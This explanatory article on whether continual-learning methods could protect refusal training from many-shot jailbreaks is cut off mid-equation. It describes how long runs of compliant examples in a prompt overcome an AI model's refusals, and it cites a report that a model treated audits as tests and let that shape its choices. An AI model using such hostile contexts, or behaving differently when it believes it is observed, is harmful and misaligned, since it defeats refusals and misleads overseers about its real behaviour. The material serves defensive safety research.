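# Can continual learning techniques make safety training resist in-context overwriting?

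## What does it mean for examples in a prompt to override refusal training?

In-context overwriting is the loss of a language model's trained behaviour while its prompt contains examples of the opposite behaviour. It matters for safety when the trained behaviour is refusing harmful requests. A model that refuses a harmful request presented alone may answer it after a long series of examples in which an assistant complies. When the examples are removed, the model refuses again. Continual learning, the study of how to train one network on a sequence of tasks without losing the earlier ones, has produced many remedies for a loss that looks similar. Whether any of them could protect refusals depends on how similar the two kinds of loss are.

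### Weights, prompts and refusals

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. At each step of training, a program runs the network on some examples and computes a loss, which is high when the network gave the desired output a low probability. The program then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

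w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size.

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it by running further gradient steps on a smaller dataset chosen for some behaviour. Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning. The data may consist of harmful requests paired with written refusals, or the model may produce its own replies and receive a higher reward for declining. After the developer releases the model, using it does not change its weights.

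The prompt, the text that a model reads before it replies, can change the model's behaviour too. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with an English word alone, the model will usually supply the French, even though nobody asked for a translation. Researchers call this in-context learning, because examples in the prompt change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. They call each example a shot. For a long time, only a few shots would fit in a prompt. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that a typical model at the start of 2023 could read about 4,000 tokens at once, the length of a long essay, but that by April 2024 some could read a million or more.

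### From a handful of examples to hundreds

A hostile context is a prompt full of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. After a handful of these examples, a safety-trained model will probably still refuse the next request, as Anthropic found, but after a very large number it often will not. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) measured this change, mostly on Claude 2.0. On requests concerning violence and hatred, deception, discrimination and regulated goods, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The share of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. In a second test, which used yes-or-no questions about malign traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B give the undesirable answers. These models date from 2023, so the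 numbers should not be taken to describe current ones.

The examples did not have to match the final request. When Claude 2.0 was given requests that involved deception, examples from a broad mix of other categories overcame its refusals about as well as examples of deception did. Examples from a single unrelated category, discrimination, did not. This means the model had picked up something more general than answers to similar questions, though what models learn from examples differs from one model to another.

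Researchers measure this in two ways. The first is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing, usually as judged by an automatic classifier. This is easy to understand, but it can't distinguish between models that rarely comply. A model that complies once in ten thousand attempts and one that complies once in a thousand will both score about zero on a test of a hundred requests, even though the second complies ten times as often.

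The finer measure is the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply. The experimenter takes a prewritten harmful reply, finds the probability P that the model assigns to it after a given prompt, and averages −log P over many requests. A reply the model is certain to give scores 0, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores about 6.9, so higher values mean more resistance. Anil and colleagues point out that this measure detects changes even when attacks still very rarely succeed.

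Measuring the probability a model gives to a compliant answer has drawbacks of its own. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which is why the experiments left out Google DeepMind's models. It also covers only one wording of the answer. A model could comply every time and still give any single paragraph a low probability, because there are many ways to phrase the same answer. This problem nearly disappears with yes-or-no questions, since the whole reply is one word.

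### The power law

Plotted against the number of shots, the negative log-likelihood fell along a regular curve on every harmful task that Anil and colleagues tried. With n for the number of shots, the curve is

−E[log P(harmful reply | n shots)] = C · n^(−α) + K

where E means the average over requests. Suppose first that K is zero. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(resistance) = log C − α · log n, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. C fixes the height at which the line starts, and this is the intercept. The exponent α fixes how steeply it falls, and this is the slope. Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how the model behaves with no examples at all. Strictly, the line starts at one shot, because zero has no logarithm.

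The table shows three hypothetical models answering a yes-or-no question. Each cell gives the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer, with the corresponding probability in brackets.

| Shots | Original model (C = 8, α = 0.5) | Higher intercept (C = 16, α = 0.5) | Gentler slope (C = 8, α = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 (0.03%) | 16.0 (0.00001%) | 8.0 (0.03%) |
| 4 | 4.0 (1.8%) | 8.0 (0.03%) | 5.7 (0.3%) |
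| 16 | 2.0 (14%) | 4.0 (1.8%) | 4.0 (1.8%) |
| 64 | 1.0 (37%) | 2.0 (14%) | 2.8 (6%) |
| 256 | 0.5 (61%) | 1.0 (37%) | 2.0 (14%) |
| 1,024 | 0.25 (78%) | 0.5 (61%) | 1.4 (24%) |

Doubling C makes the harmful answer thousands of times less likely at one shot, but it only moves the original column down a row. The model with the doubled C takes four times as many shots to fall to the same resistance as the original. In general, resistance falls to a level L at n = (C/L)^(1/α) shots, so multiplying C by r multiplies the required number of shots by r^(1/α), whatever the level. A gentler slope makes no difference at one shot but helps more as the prompt grows. The original model reaches a 37% chance of the harmful answer at 64 shots, the one with the higher intercept at 256, and the one with the gentler slope at 4,096. The last two models tie at 16 shots, so tests on shorter prompts would favor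 the one with the higher intercept, even though it is less resistant on longer prompts.

If the slope were zero, examples would have no effect, however many there were. Raising the constant K would also help, because resistance never falls below it. If K were 2, no number of shots could push the probability in this example above about 14%. Anil and colleagues therefore conclude that a lasting defence must lower the slope or raise K. They doubt that raising the intercept alone would be enough, although it might be for a model with a short enough context window. Whether alignment training can change the slope is an empirical question, but in their experiments it mainly changed the intercept.

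Changing the speaker labels in the examples shifted the intercept but left the slope roughly unchanged. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer examples.

The same kind of curve appeared on tasks unrelated to harm, such as trivia, logic and common-sense questions, where more examples made the right answer more likely. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that hostile contexts work through ordinary in-context learning. If they are right, a defence must restrain the same ability that users rely on whenever they show a model what they want.

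### Forgetting, and the proposed analogy

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp decline in an earlier skill when training on something new changes a network's weights. For example, consider a network with a single weight w, where the loss is (w − 1)² on the old task and (w + 1)² on the new one. Training on the old task brings w to 1, where the old loss is zero. The network then trains on the new task with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient at w = 1 is 4, so the first step takes w to 0.6, and the second takes it to 0.28. The weight ends up near −1, where the new loss is close to zero and the old loss is about 4. Training on the new task doesn't measure this increase in the old loss, because the loss being minimized doesn't include the old task.

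Stopping halfway, at w = 0, would leave a loss of 1 on both tasks. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (keeping what the network already does well) and plasticity (the capacity to learn something else). The trade-off is unavoidable with one weight, but a network with billions of weights may have settings that suit both tasks. Much of continual learning consists of ways to steer training towards those settings, for instance by mixing in stored examples of the old task or penalizing changes to the weights that the old task depends on.

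In the analogy between continual learning and hostile contexts, refusing harmful requests is the old task, which the model learned in fine-tuning, and complying with them is the new task. The examples in the prompt are the new task's training data. Reading them is the update, so each additional example acts like another gradient step away from refusal. In-context overwriting is then a form of catastrophic forgetting, and the model's readiness to learn from its prompt is its plasticity. Methods that protect old skills from new training might therefore also protect refusals from new examples.

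Hostile examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so their effect ends with the conversation, whereas a network that has forgotten a task during training stays that way until someone retrains it. In continual learning, the person who wants to preserve the old skill usually runs the new training too, and can change the data, the loss or the update step. When a model reads a prompt, there is no loss to add a penalty to and no training program to change, and the data come from whoever wrote the prompt. The analogy is useful in practice only if reading a prompt resembles a gradient step closely enough that a method designed for training has some counterpart for prompts.

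The power law does not settle how the examples override refusal training, because several accounts fit it and only some of them involve anything like a gradient step. Anil and colleagues remark that their curves are reminiscent of the ones that describe how pretraining and fine-tuning improve with scale. But when they analysed simplified induction heads, which are network components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came after it, two different mechanisms of this kind produced similar power laws. They also cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that treats the model as performing Bayesian inference, revising its estimate of what sort of text it is reading. On that assumption, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour the model is capable of.

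### Where current models stand

In late 2026 the large developers report how well refusals hold over long conversations, which is a related but different test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, describes the method. Policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics. Another Claude model plays that user, and the score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The tested model writes its own earlier replies in these conversations, so if it refuses early, its context fills with refusals. By contrast, in a hostile context someone else has written all the earlier replies, and every one of them complies.

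On single harmful requests sent without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, compared with 97.09% for the earlier Mythos 5. It refused none of the harmless requests in the companion test. The grading was strict, and many of the replies marked as failures discouraged the activity but contained some procedural detail. With the claude.ai system prompt in place, the harmless rate rose to 99.53%. Since a system prompt is just text in the model's context, context can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them.

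The same model did worse in longer exchanges. In the child safety tests, it handled 99.90% of single harmful requests safely but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of conversations, give or take six points. The system prompt raised the second figure to 100%. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, since a conversation offers many chances to fail and a single failure makes the whole conversation count as failed. But reviewers also saw the model sometimes relax a limit it had already set, and Anthropic writes that sustaining judgments over a long conversation "remains an area for improvement". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed three weeks later, reports better results than Claude Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but worse results in those about surveillance and influence operations.

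OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise treats multi-turn attempts to get round refusals separately from fixed prompts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that refusal training can also vary a good deal between versions of one model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external classifiers switched off, on requests for help evading biological screening, and the model rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every time. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the behaviour users see in the finished product depends on several layers of safeguards and not on refusal training alone.

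None of these scores measures how resistance changes as the number of examples grows, so they can't be used to estimate an intercept or slope for a 2026 model or to update the 2023 curves. Developers' tests also need to be read with caution because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audit is separate from the refusal tests, but conversations with simulated users are also staged, and a model that recognises this may refuse more firmly than it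 would with a real person.

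## How can reading examples amount to a training step?

In one very simple setting, where a single attention layer performs linear regression, reading examples has exactly the same effect as a gradient step. Attention layers carry information from one token to another in transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models.

### One gradient step, written two ways

Suppose a prompt contains n solved examples followed by a new question. Each example is a list of numbers x_i, its features, together with a label y_i. The question is a list x with no label. A linear model predicts the label by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results, which is written w · x. Its loss on the examples is half the average squared error:

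L(w) = (1/2n) · Σ (w · x_i − y_i)²

From starting weights w₀, one gradient step with learning rate η gives

w₁ = w₀ + (η/n) · Σ (y_i − w₀ · x_i) x_i

The part in brackets is the error on example i, meaning the label minus the model's prediction. Each example moves the weights along its own features, and a larger error moves them further. Applying the new weights to the question gives

w₁ · x = w₀ · x + (η/n) · Σ (y_i − w₀ · x_i)(x_i · x)

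The right-hand side gives the new prediction without the need to store w₁. It starts with the old prediction and, for each example, adds the error times x_i · x, which measures how similar the example's features are to the question's.

An attention layer computes sums of this kind. It multiplies each token's vector by stored matrices to get three vectors, called the query, key and value. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with the other tokens' keys, then adds up their values, weighting each value by how well its key matches the query. In a standard transformer, a function called softmax first turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention omits softmax and uses the dot product of query and key as the weight.

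von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down matrices that make a linear attention layer reproduce the gradient step. The key of each example is x_i, the query is x, the value is the error, and a final matrix multiplies the sum by η/n. The value matrix contains w₀, so the layer can compute each error, and the question's token starts out holding the old prediction. (Their version reverses the signs and flips them back at the end.)

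This proves only that suitable matrices exist. To see whether training would find them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on random regression problems, with ten examples of ten features each. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step from zero weights, and its matrices matched the hand-written ones after rescaling. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer's predictions worsened along with those of the gradient step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than this one step.

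Each additional layer can take another gradient step. The deeper networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained did better than plain gradient descent, and behaved like a variant of it that also transforms the inputs between steps. The match was weaker when the networks included softmax. The construction needs a question and its answer in the same token, but ordinary text puts them in different tokens. An earlier layer can copy them into one token, and a two-layer network trained on separate tokens matched one gradient step, though not two. The researchers expect these results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

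### The same algebra for attention in general

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the same rearrangement to attention without assuming a regression problem. They started from a linear layer with weight matrix W₀ that has already had some gradient training. The training has added one term per example, an error signal e_i times the example's input x_i written as a row. For a new input x, the layer's output is

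(W₀ + Σ e_i x_iᵀ) x = W₀ x + Σ e_i (x_iᵀ x)

The left side describes a layer with updated weights. The right side describes the original layer plus linear attention over the training examples, with the inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Two expressions related in this way are called dual forms. Dai and colleagues then ran the argument backwards. If the examples in a prompt have keys k_i and values v_i, and the current token has query q, then linear attention outputs

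W_rest q + Σ v_i (k_iᵀ q) = (W_rest + Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q

Here W_rest represents attention to everything in the prompt except the examples. The sum Σ v_i k_iᵀ acts like a weight update that the examples produce.

This differs from actual training in two ways. First, Dai and colleagues dropped softmax to simplify the analysis. Softmax weights sum to one, so examples in a real prompt do more than add a term: they also take attention away from the rest of the prompt, such as a system prompt. Second, the values in a pretrained language model may not be prediction errors. They are in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, but only because the matrices were chosen to produce them. In a pretrained model, the value is whatever the value matrix produces from the token. Dai and colleagues call these values "meta-gradients" by analogy with error signals, but the algebra would hold even if they had nothing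 to do with errors, so they also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in trained GPT models.

### A refusal with one weight

A model with one weight and one feature shows what the equivalence would mean for refusals. The feature x is always 1, so the output equals the weight. An output of −1 means refusing, and +1 means complying. After refusal training, the weight is −1. The prompt contains examples labelled +1, and the learning rate is 0.1.

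The error on each example is 1 − (−1) = 2, so each contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the layer sums the contributions, the output after n examples is −1 + 0.2n, which reaches zero, the boundary between refusing and complying, at five examples. If the layer divides the sum by n, as in the loss above, the output is −0.8 for any number of examples. The table also includes ordinary training on one example at a time, which recomputes the error after every step.

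| Examples | Contributions summed | Contributions averaged | One step per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.80 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −0.80 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 3.00 | −0.80 | 0.76 |

The summed version overshoots the label because it measures every error at the starting weight. With one step per example, the prediction crosses zero at the seventh example and then settles towards 1. So "each example acts like a gradient step" could describe a model that any long enough prompt will overturn, or a model on which a thousand examples have no more effect than a single example.

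Published constructions differ on this point. The one by von Oswald and colleagues averages over the examples by including a factor of 1/n in its matrices. But the matrices are stored, so the factor doesn't change when the prompt gets longer. A layer built for ten examples and given twenty would take a step twice as large as a true average would give.

Softmax attention takes a weighted average, since its weights sum to one. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, proved that if the inputs keep coming from one stable distribution, the output of a softmax attention layer approaches a fixed limit as the context grows. The average squared distance from the limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the context length. For linear regression, if the layer has suitable matrices, the limit points in the same direction as one gradient step from zero weights. More examples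 then make the step more accurate without making it larger.

The many-shot measurements, in which harmful replies were still becoming more common at nearly 70,000 tokens, count against the flat column in the table, but they don't rule out averaging. Examples share attention with everything else in a prompt. Suppose the other text gets as much weight as ten examples would and doesn't shift the output either way. Ten examples then have half of the total weight and a hundred have 91%, so their influence keeps growing, ever more slowly, towards a ceiling. Varied examples can also add information that identical ones don't.

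### Where the step starts

The example assumes that the implicit training starts from −1, where refusal training left the weight. Most of the theory assumes it starts from zero. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied nonzero starting points in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*. In their regression problems, the true weights vary from task to task around a fixed average w*. A learner has no reason to favor positive or negative weights before it sees examples if w* is zero, but otherwise a good learner should start from w*, just as a model trained to refuse should start from refusal.

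They proved that linear attention then can't, in general, match one gradient step, however many attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) it has. Once there is one more head than there are features, adding heads doesn't reduce the best achievable error. This happens because the question's token has an empty slot where the label would go. Researchers usually fill the slot with zero, which serves as the layer's initial guess. If they fill it with w* · x, the starting weights' prediction, a single head can reproduce the gradient step exactly.

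In the one-weight example, the right initial guess is −1, and one averaged step takes it to −0.8. If the slot holds 0 instead and everything else stays the same, the output is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, and a single example appears to overturn the refusal. Xie and colleagues describe the result of a mismatch as a constant bias, which here is an error of 1 however many examples there are.

A complete transformer block can supply the starting point in another way. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) shows that attention combined with a further linear layer can implement one gradient step from a learned starting point. Xie and colleagues also had two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, rate how similar two sentences were, and found that adding an explicit initial guess to the prompts reduced the models' errors. This fits the theory, but a hint about the answer could help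 for many reasons, and their proofs cover only linear regression with linear attention.

If the gradient picture is right, refusal training can affect both the starting point and the step size, with different results. Take the summed version of the example and move the starting weight from −1 to −2. The error on each example rises to 3, so each contributes 0.3, and crossing zero takes seven examples instead of five. Even from −10 it takes only ten, because the updates under squared error grow with the weight's distance from the target. Language models train on a logarithmic loss, which limits the size of each update. With the one-weight version of that loss, crossing zero takes 14 examples from −1, 23 from −2 and about 100 from −10, so a stronger starting refusal adds more to the number required. Halving the learning rate doubles that number under either loss. But the learning rate in these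 constructions is a property of the attention layer, and a lower one would also weaken learning from harmless examples.

### An exact equivalence for any prompt

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) found an equivalence that doesn't depend on linear attention or on regression. It concerns the part of a transformer block after the attention layer, where a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes the attention layer's output and processes each token separately. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W.

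Consider one token, such as the last token of a request. Let a₀ be the attention layer's output at that token when the prompt doesn't include the examples, and a₁ its output when it does. The difference δ = a₁ − a₀ is everything the examples have contributed at this point. With the examples present, the MLP computes

W a₁ = W a₀ + W δ

Now remove the examples, so that attention outputs a₀ again, and look for a change ΔW that makes the MLP compute the same thing as before. It must satisfy (W + ΔW) a₀ = W a₁, or more simply ΔW a₀ = W δ. Many matrices do. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

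ΔW = (W δ) a₀ᵀ / ‖a₀‖²

Here a₀ᵀ is a₀ written as a row, and ‖a₀‖² is the sum of its squared entries. We can check the formula by multiplying both sides by a₀. Since a₀ᵀ a₀ equals ‖a₀‖², the two cancel, leaving W δ. The formula multiplies one column by one row, so the resulting matrix has rank 1, the lowest rank a non-zero matrix can have. It has no effect on inputs at right angles to a₀.

Real transformer blocks also carry the attention output around the MLP and add it back afterwards. To account for this, Dherin and colleagues add δ to one of the block's bias vectors, which are stored numbers that the block adds to its output. In a stack of blocks, each block gets its own pair of changes. When they checked the result on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the two calculations agreed to within about one part in a million.

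Many recent models have no bias vectors. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, worked out the corresponding changes for the designs used in Gemma, Llama, Falcon and others. In one test, they gave a small Gemma 3 model a one-line writing prompt. At high numerical precision, a copy with altered weights and no prompt picked the same token as the prompted model at every step.

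### One change for every token

The researchers had to recompute those altered weights for every token, because both a₀ and δ depend on the token being processed. For example, suppose W is the single row (1, 1), and that for one request a₀ = (1, 0) and the examples change it to (1, 2). The MLP's first output rises from 1 to 3, and the formula gives ΔW = (2, 0), so the altered matrix is (3, 1).

Suppose that in a second request a₀ = (0, 1) and the examples change it to (2, 1). The output should again rise from 1 to 3, but the matrix (3, 1) gives 1, the same output as without the examples. This request needs the matrix (1, 3). The matrix (3, 3) gives the correct output for both requests, but not for a third in which a₀ = (1, 1) and the examples change it to (1, 3). The correct output there is 4, and (3, 3) gives 6.

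This is a serious obstacle to borrowing methods from continual learning. A weight penalty, for example, compares the weights before and after training, but reading a hostile context doesn't produce a single set of updated weights to compare. Each token of each request has its own hypothetical weight matrix, which the model never computes. Cancelling the change for a particular token is possible in principle, but it requires knowing a₀, the output attention would have produced without the examples. Cancelling the change completely, at every layer, is the same as deleting the examples from the prompt.

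In linear attention, the sum Σ v_i k_iᵀ in Dai and colleagues' formula depends only on the examples, so it is one fixed matrix that applies to every later query. Softmax attention has no such fixed matrix, because the weight on each example also depends on how the query matches every other token. Architectures that update a memory by gradient steps as they read also have a stored object that a method could protect, but a standard transformer does not.

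A single matrix might still be a good approximation. Using a one-layer network trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues computed the exact changes for up to 100 queries with the same context and fitted one fixed matrix to all of them. The more queries they used, the better the matrix worked on queries outside the set. Harmful requests vary much more than regression inputs, so a matrix fitted to some of them could work poorly on others.

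### Is it the gradient of anything useful?

The equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it can't by itself show that the model is learning from the examples. Dherin and colleagues show that, as the prompt grows token by token, each addition to ΔW has the form of a gradient step with a learning rate of 1/‖a₀‖². But they point out that this form follows from algebra alone, because one can write down a loss with the required gradient for any change in weights.

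In the one-weight model, moving the weight from −1 to −0.8, which weakens the refusal, is a gradient step of size 0.1 on the loss −2w. Moving it from −1 to −1.2, which strengthens the refusal, is a gradient step of the same size on the loss 2w. Each loss is derived from a change that has already happened, so neither can be used to predict which way the examples will push the weight.

The analogy with forgetting needs a stronger claim, that the change follows the gradient of a loss specified in advance, such as the error on the examples' labels. Without such a loss, there is no new task whose gradient could conflict with the old one. Dherin and colleagues derive one for linear attention with specially chosen matrices, which gives the same least-squares step as von Oswald and colleagues. For softmax attention, their evidence is experimental. They fine-tuned the MLP weights of a regression transformer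 on a set of examples, and compared the result with the implicit weight changes caused by putting the same examples in the prompt. The error on new questions fell in much the same way in both cases, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions.

That is good evidence about small networks trained only to do regression in context. A language model learns to predict text, and on the Bayesian account it could respond to a run of compliant replies without computing any error on them. Goldwaser and colleagues say of their own result that being able to rewrite a context as a weight change doesn't imply that the transformer is running that learning algorithm. Experiments are needed to test whether trained language models behave as if they were running it.

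## Does the equivalence hold in real language models?

The equivalence holds only loosely in real language models. When researchers give a pretrained model the same examples as a prompt and as fine-tuning data, the two versions can reach similar accuracy, but they make different errors, have different internal states and depend to different degrees on the order of the examples. The most direct argument that hostile examples in a prompt act as harmful fine-tuning relies on an equation that assumes what it is meant to prove.

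### From regression to language

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that, for linear attention, some setting of a transformer's weights makes reading examples equal to gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) distinguished this result from the claim that the weights a language model learns from ordinary text have the same effect whatever the task, which does not follow from the proof.

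The networks in the regression experiments were trained only on regression problems, and their prompts contained everything needed for the answer. A language model given a list of English words with their French translations, by contrast, has probably already learned the French for the next word, and the examples only indicate that the task is translation. Hostile examples may work the same way, by indicating which kind of text to produce among those the model can already write.

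The matrices in the proof also look unlike those in real models. Shen and colleagues calculated that a version large enough for LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99% of their entries equal to zero. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because writing the same vectors in different coordinates would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes. Evidence from GPT-J, another early model, doesn't have this problem. Its weights kept changing over a stretch of training while its ability to learn from examples stayed about the same, so that ability can't depend on one exact setting of the weights.

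Dai and colleagues tested pretrained GPT models, but with a design that favoured agreement between prompting and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, taking one step per example in the order the examples appeared in the prompt. The resulting changes resembled the effects of the prompt more than random changes did. This is a weak test, since any two changes that improve a model's answers may resemble each other more than they resemble noise. The attention patterns of the prompted and fine-tuned models had a cosine similarity of at most 0.687, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

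### The same examples by both routes

Shen and colleagues compared prompting with more ordinary fine-tuning. They prompted LLaMA-7B with one to eight examples of a classification task, such as sorting news stories by topic. They fine-tuned other copies on the same examples for 200 passes, updating either all the weights or only the value matrix of a single layer. The ten most probable tokens overlapped less between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one than between two prompted models given the same examples in different orders.

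Prompting was usually more accurate as well. On the news task, fine-tuning reached 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512. But the theory describes one or a few small steps, and making 200 passes over eight examples instead makes the model more likely to memorise them. Most pairs of fine-tuned copies from different learning rates and stages of training also had few top tokens in common, so a low overlap doesn't reliably distinguish a different kind of learning from a different training run.

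The order of the examples gives a cleaner test. A gradient step on the average loss doesn't depend on order, but the prompted model's probabilities changed when the researchers shuffled its eight examples. This rules out an exact match between prompting and a single averaged step, though the two could still be loosely similar. Training on one example at a time does depend on order, but in their tests prompting depended on it more.

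*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave both methods the same examples in the same order. The main model, Llama3-8B, had to label pairs of whole numbers below 100 as "Baz" or "Rud". If each pair is a point on a graph, a straight line separates the two labels. The model either saw up to 200 examples of each label in its prompt or was fine-tuned on them, starting from a fresh copy of the model for each number of examples. The researchers then tested it on all 10,000 possible pairs.

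Accuracy rose at a similar rate and reached a similar level with prompting and fine-tuning, but the errors differed. The prompted model tended to extend a label to other pairs that contained a number it had already seen. Its dividing line was also biased towards the diagonal, as if the task were to say which number was larger. The fine-tuned model had a weaker bias towards the diagonal and was more confident in its answers. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that the prompted model's tendencies come from pretraining, where comparing numbers and matching repeated items are common.

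They also compared activations, the vectors that a network computes as it processes text. Fine-tuning and prompting gave similar results in the early layers. By the middle layers, fine-tuning pushed the activations for the two labels in opposite directions and removed most of the differences between questions with the same label, while prompting preserved those differences. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. The loss of differences was smaller with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to each weight matrix, but the activations still looked more like those of ordinary fine-tuning than those of prompting.

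One finding from Confavreux and colleagues suggests a different explanation for why models comply in hostile contexts. When the examples strictly alternated between two labels, the prompted model continued the pattern and ignored the numbers. It gave the first label to every question, even those the prompt had already answered with the second. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. A hostile context has the shortest possible pattern, because every reply complies, so a model could keep complying by continuing that pattern, without computing anything like an error on each example. Confavreux and colleagues didn't test refusals. They conclude that their results are better explained by the model using expectations from pretraining to infer which task it faces than by literal gradient descent.

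Hostile contexts often contain hundreds of examples, and in-context learning may resemble fine-tuning least when there are that many. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested 18 open models on strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars, so that no model could know the material beforehand. Each model received the same strings as a prompt and as fine-tuning data. The researchers then measured each version's loss on new strings. The two sets of losses would have a correlation near 1 if the same strings were easy or hard for both versions. The correlations were positive but below 0.8, and they tended to fall as the number of examples rose.

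So prompting and fine-tuning agreed most when the model had learned little from either. Fine-tuning was also more reliable. After fine-tuning on 512 strings, models of every family could tell grammatical strings from near misses almost perfectly. With 32 strings in the prompt, the most that every model could fit, results varied widely between families. Replacing the symbols with rare tokens while keeping the grammar hurt prompting much more than fine-tuning. These results weaken the idea that a longer prompt is equivalent to more training, but the study used base models with no safety training, so it doesn't show how the two methods compare on refusals.

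### Can ordinary fine-tuning find the prompt's weight change?

*IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) found a similar split inside Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models with one to four billion parameters. The researchers compared the attention layers' outputs in models that had read a set of examples with those in copies trained on the same set. The outputs were most alike in the first and last layers and diverged in the middle ones. The two versions also differed in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base with four examples, and a lower calibration error is better.

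| Task | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Calibration error, prompted | Calibration error, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 85.4% | 65.2% | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Financial-news sentiment | 63.6% | 67.4% | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| True-or-false questions | 66.0% | 52.4% | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Multiple-choice science | 87.7% | 88.3% | 0.07 | 0.07 |

On the science questions, the two routes agreed on both measures. On financial news, fine-tuning was slightly more accurate but much more overconfident. Four examples are very few for fine-tuning, so some of these gaps probably come from memorisation and would shrink with more data.

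Mishra and colleagues then trained further copies to reproduce the attention outputs that the examples had caused, but without any examples in the prompt. On film reviews, these copies reached 82.7% accuracy, close to the prompted model. A fixed change in weights can therefore imitate a prompt fairly well on a narrow task, even though the exact equivalence needs a different change for every token. Ordinary fine-tuning produced updates almost at right angles to the ones that imitated the prompt.

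That matters for methods that protect a skill by restricting how training may change the weights. If a hostile prompt corresponds to one direction of weight change and harmful fine-tuning to another, such a method could protect against the fine-tuning but not the prompt. The evidence that the directions differ is suggestive at best. Each update occupied only a few dimensions of a very large space, where unrelated directions are nearly at right angles by chance, so two ordinary fine-tuning runs might show little overlap too. The experiment also did not involve refusals.

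### The case for implicit harmful fine-tuning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, applied the gradient picture directly to refusals. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a harmful request that the model refuses without any examples before it, and recorded the activation at the request's last token after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples. They plotted these activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They chose these directions using harmful and harmless prompts without examples, so the plot shows roughly where a model separates the two kinds.

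After one example, the request's activations lay among those of the harmful prompts. By 16 examples, they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side, and the clusters for 2, 4 and 8 examples lay between these two positions in order. This is evidence that the change is gradual and that it affects how the model represents the request as well as what it writes in reply.

Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as fine-tuning on the harmful examples, and support this with three equations. The first describes real fine-tuning. Write L_i for the loss on harmful example i. With starting weights θ₀, learning rate α and N examples, the new weights are

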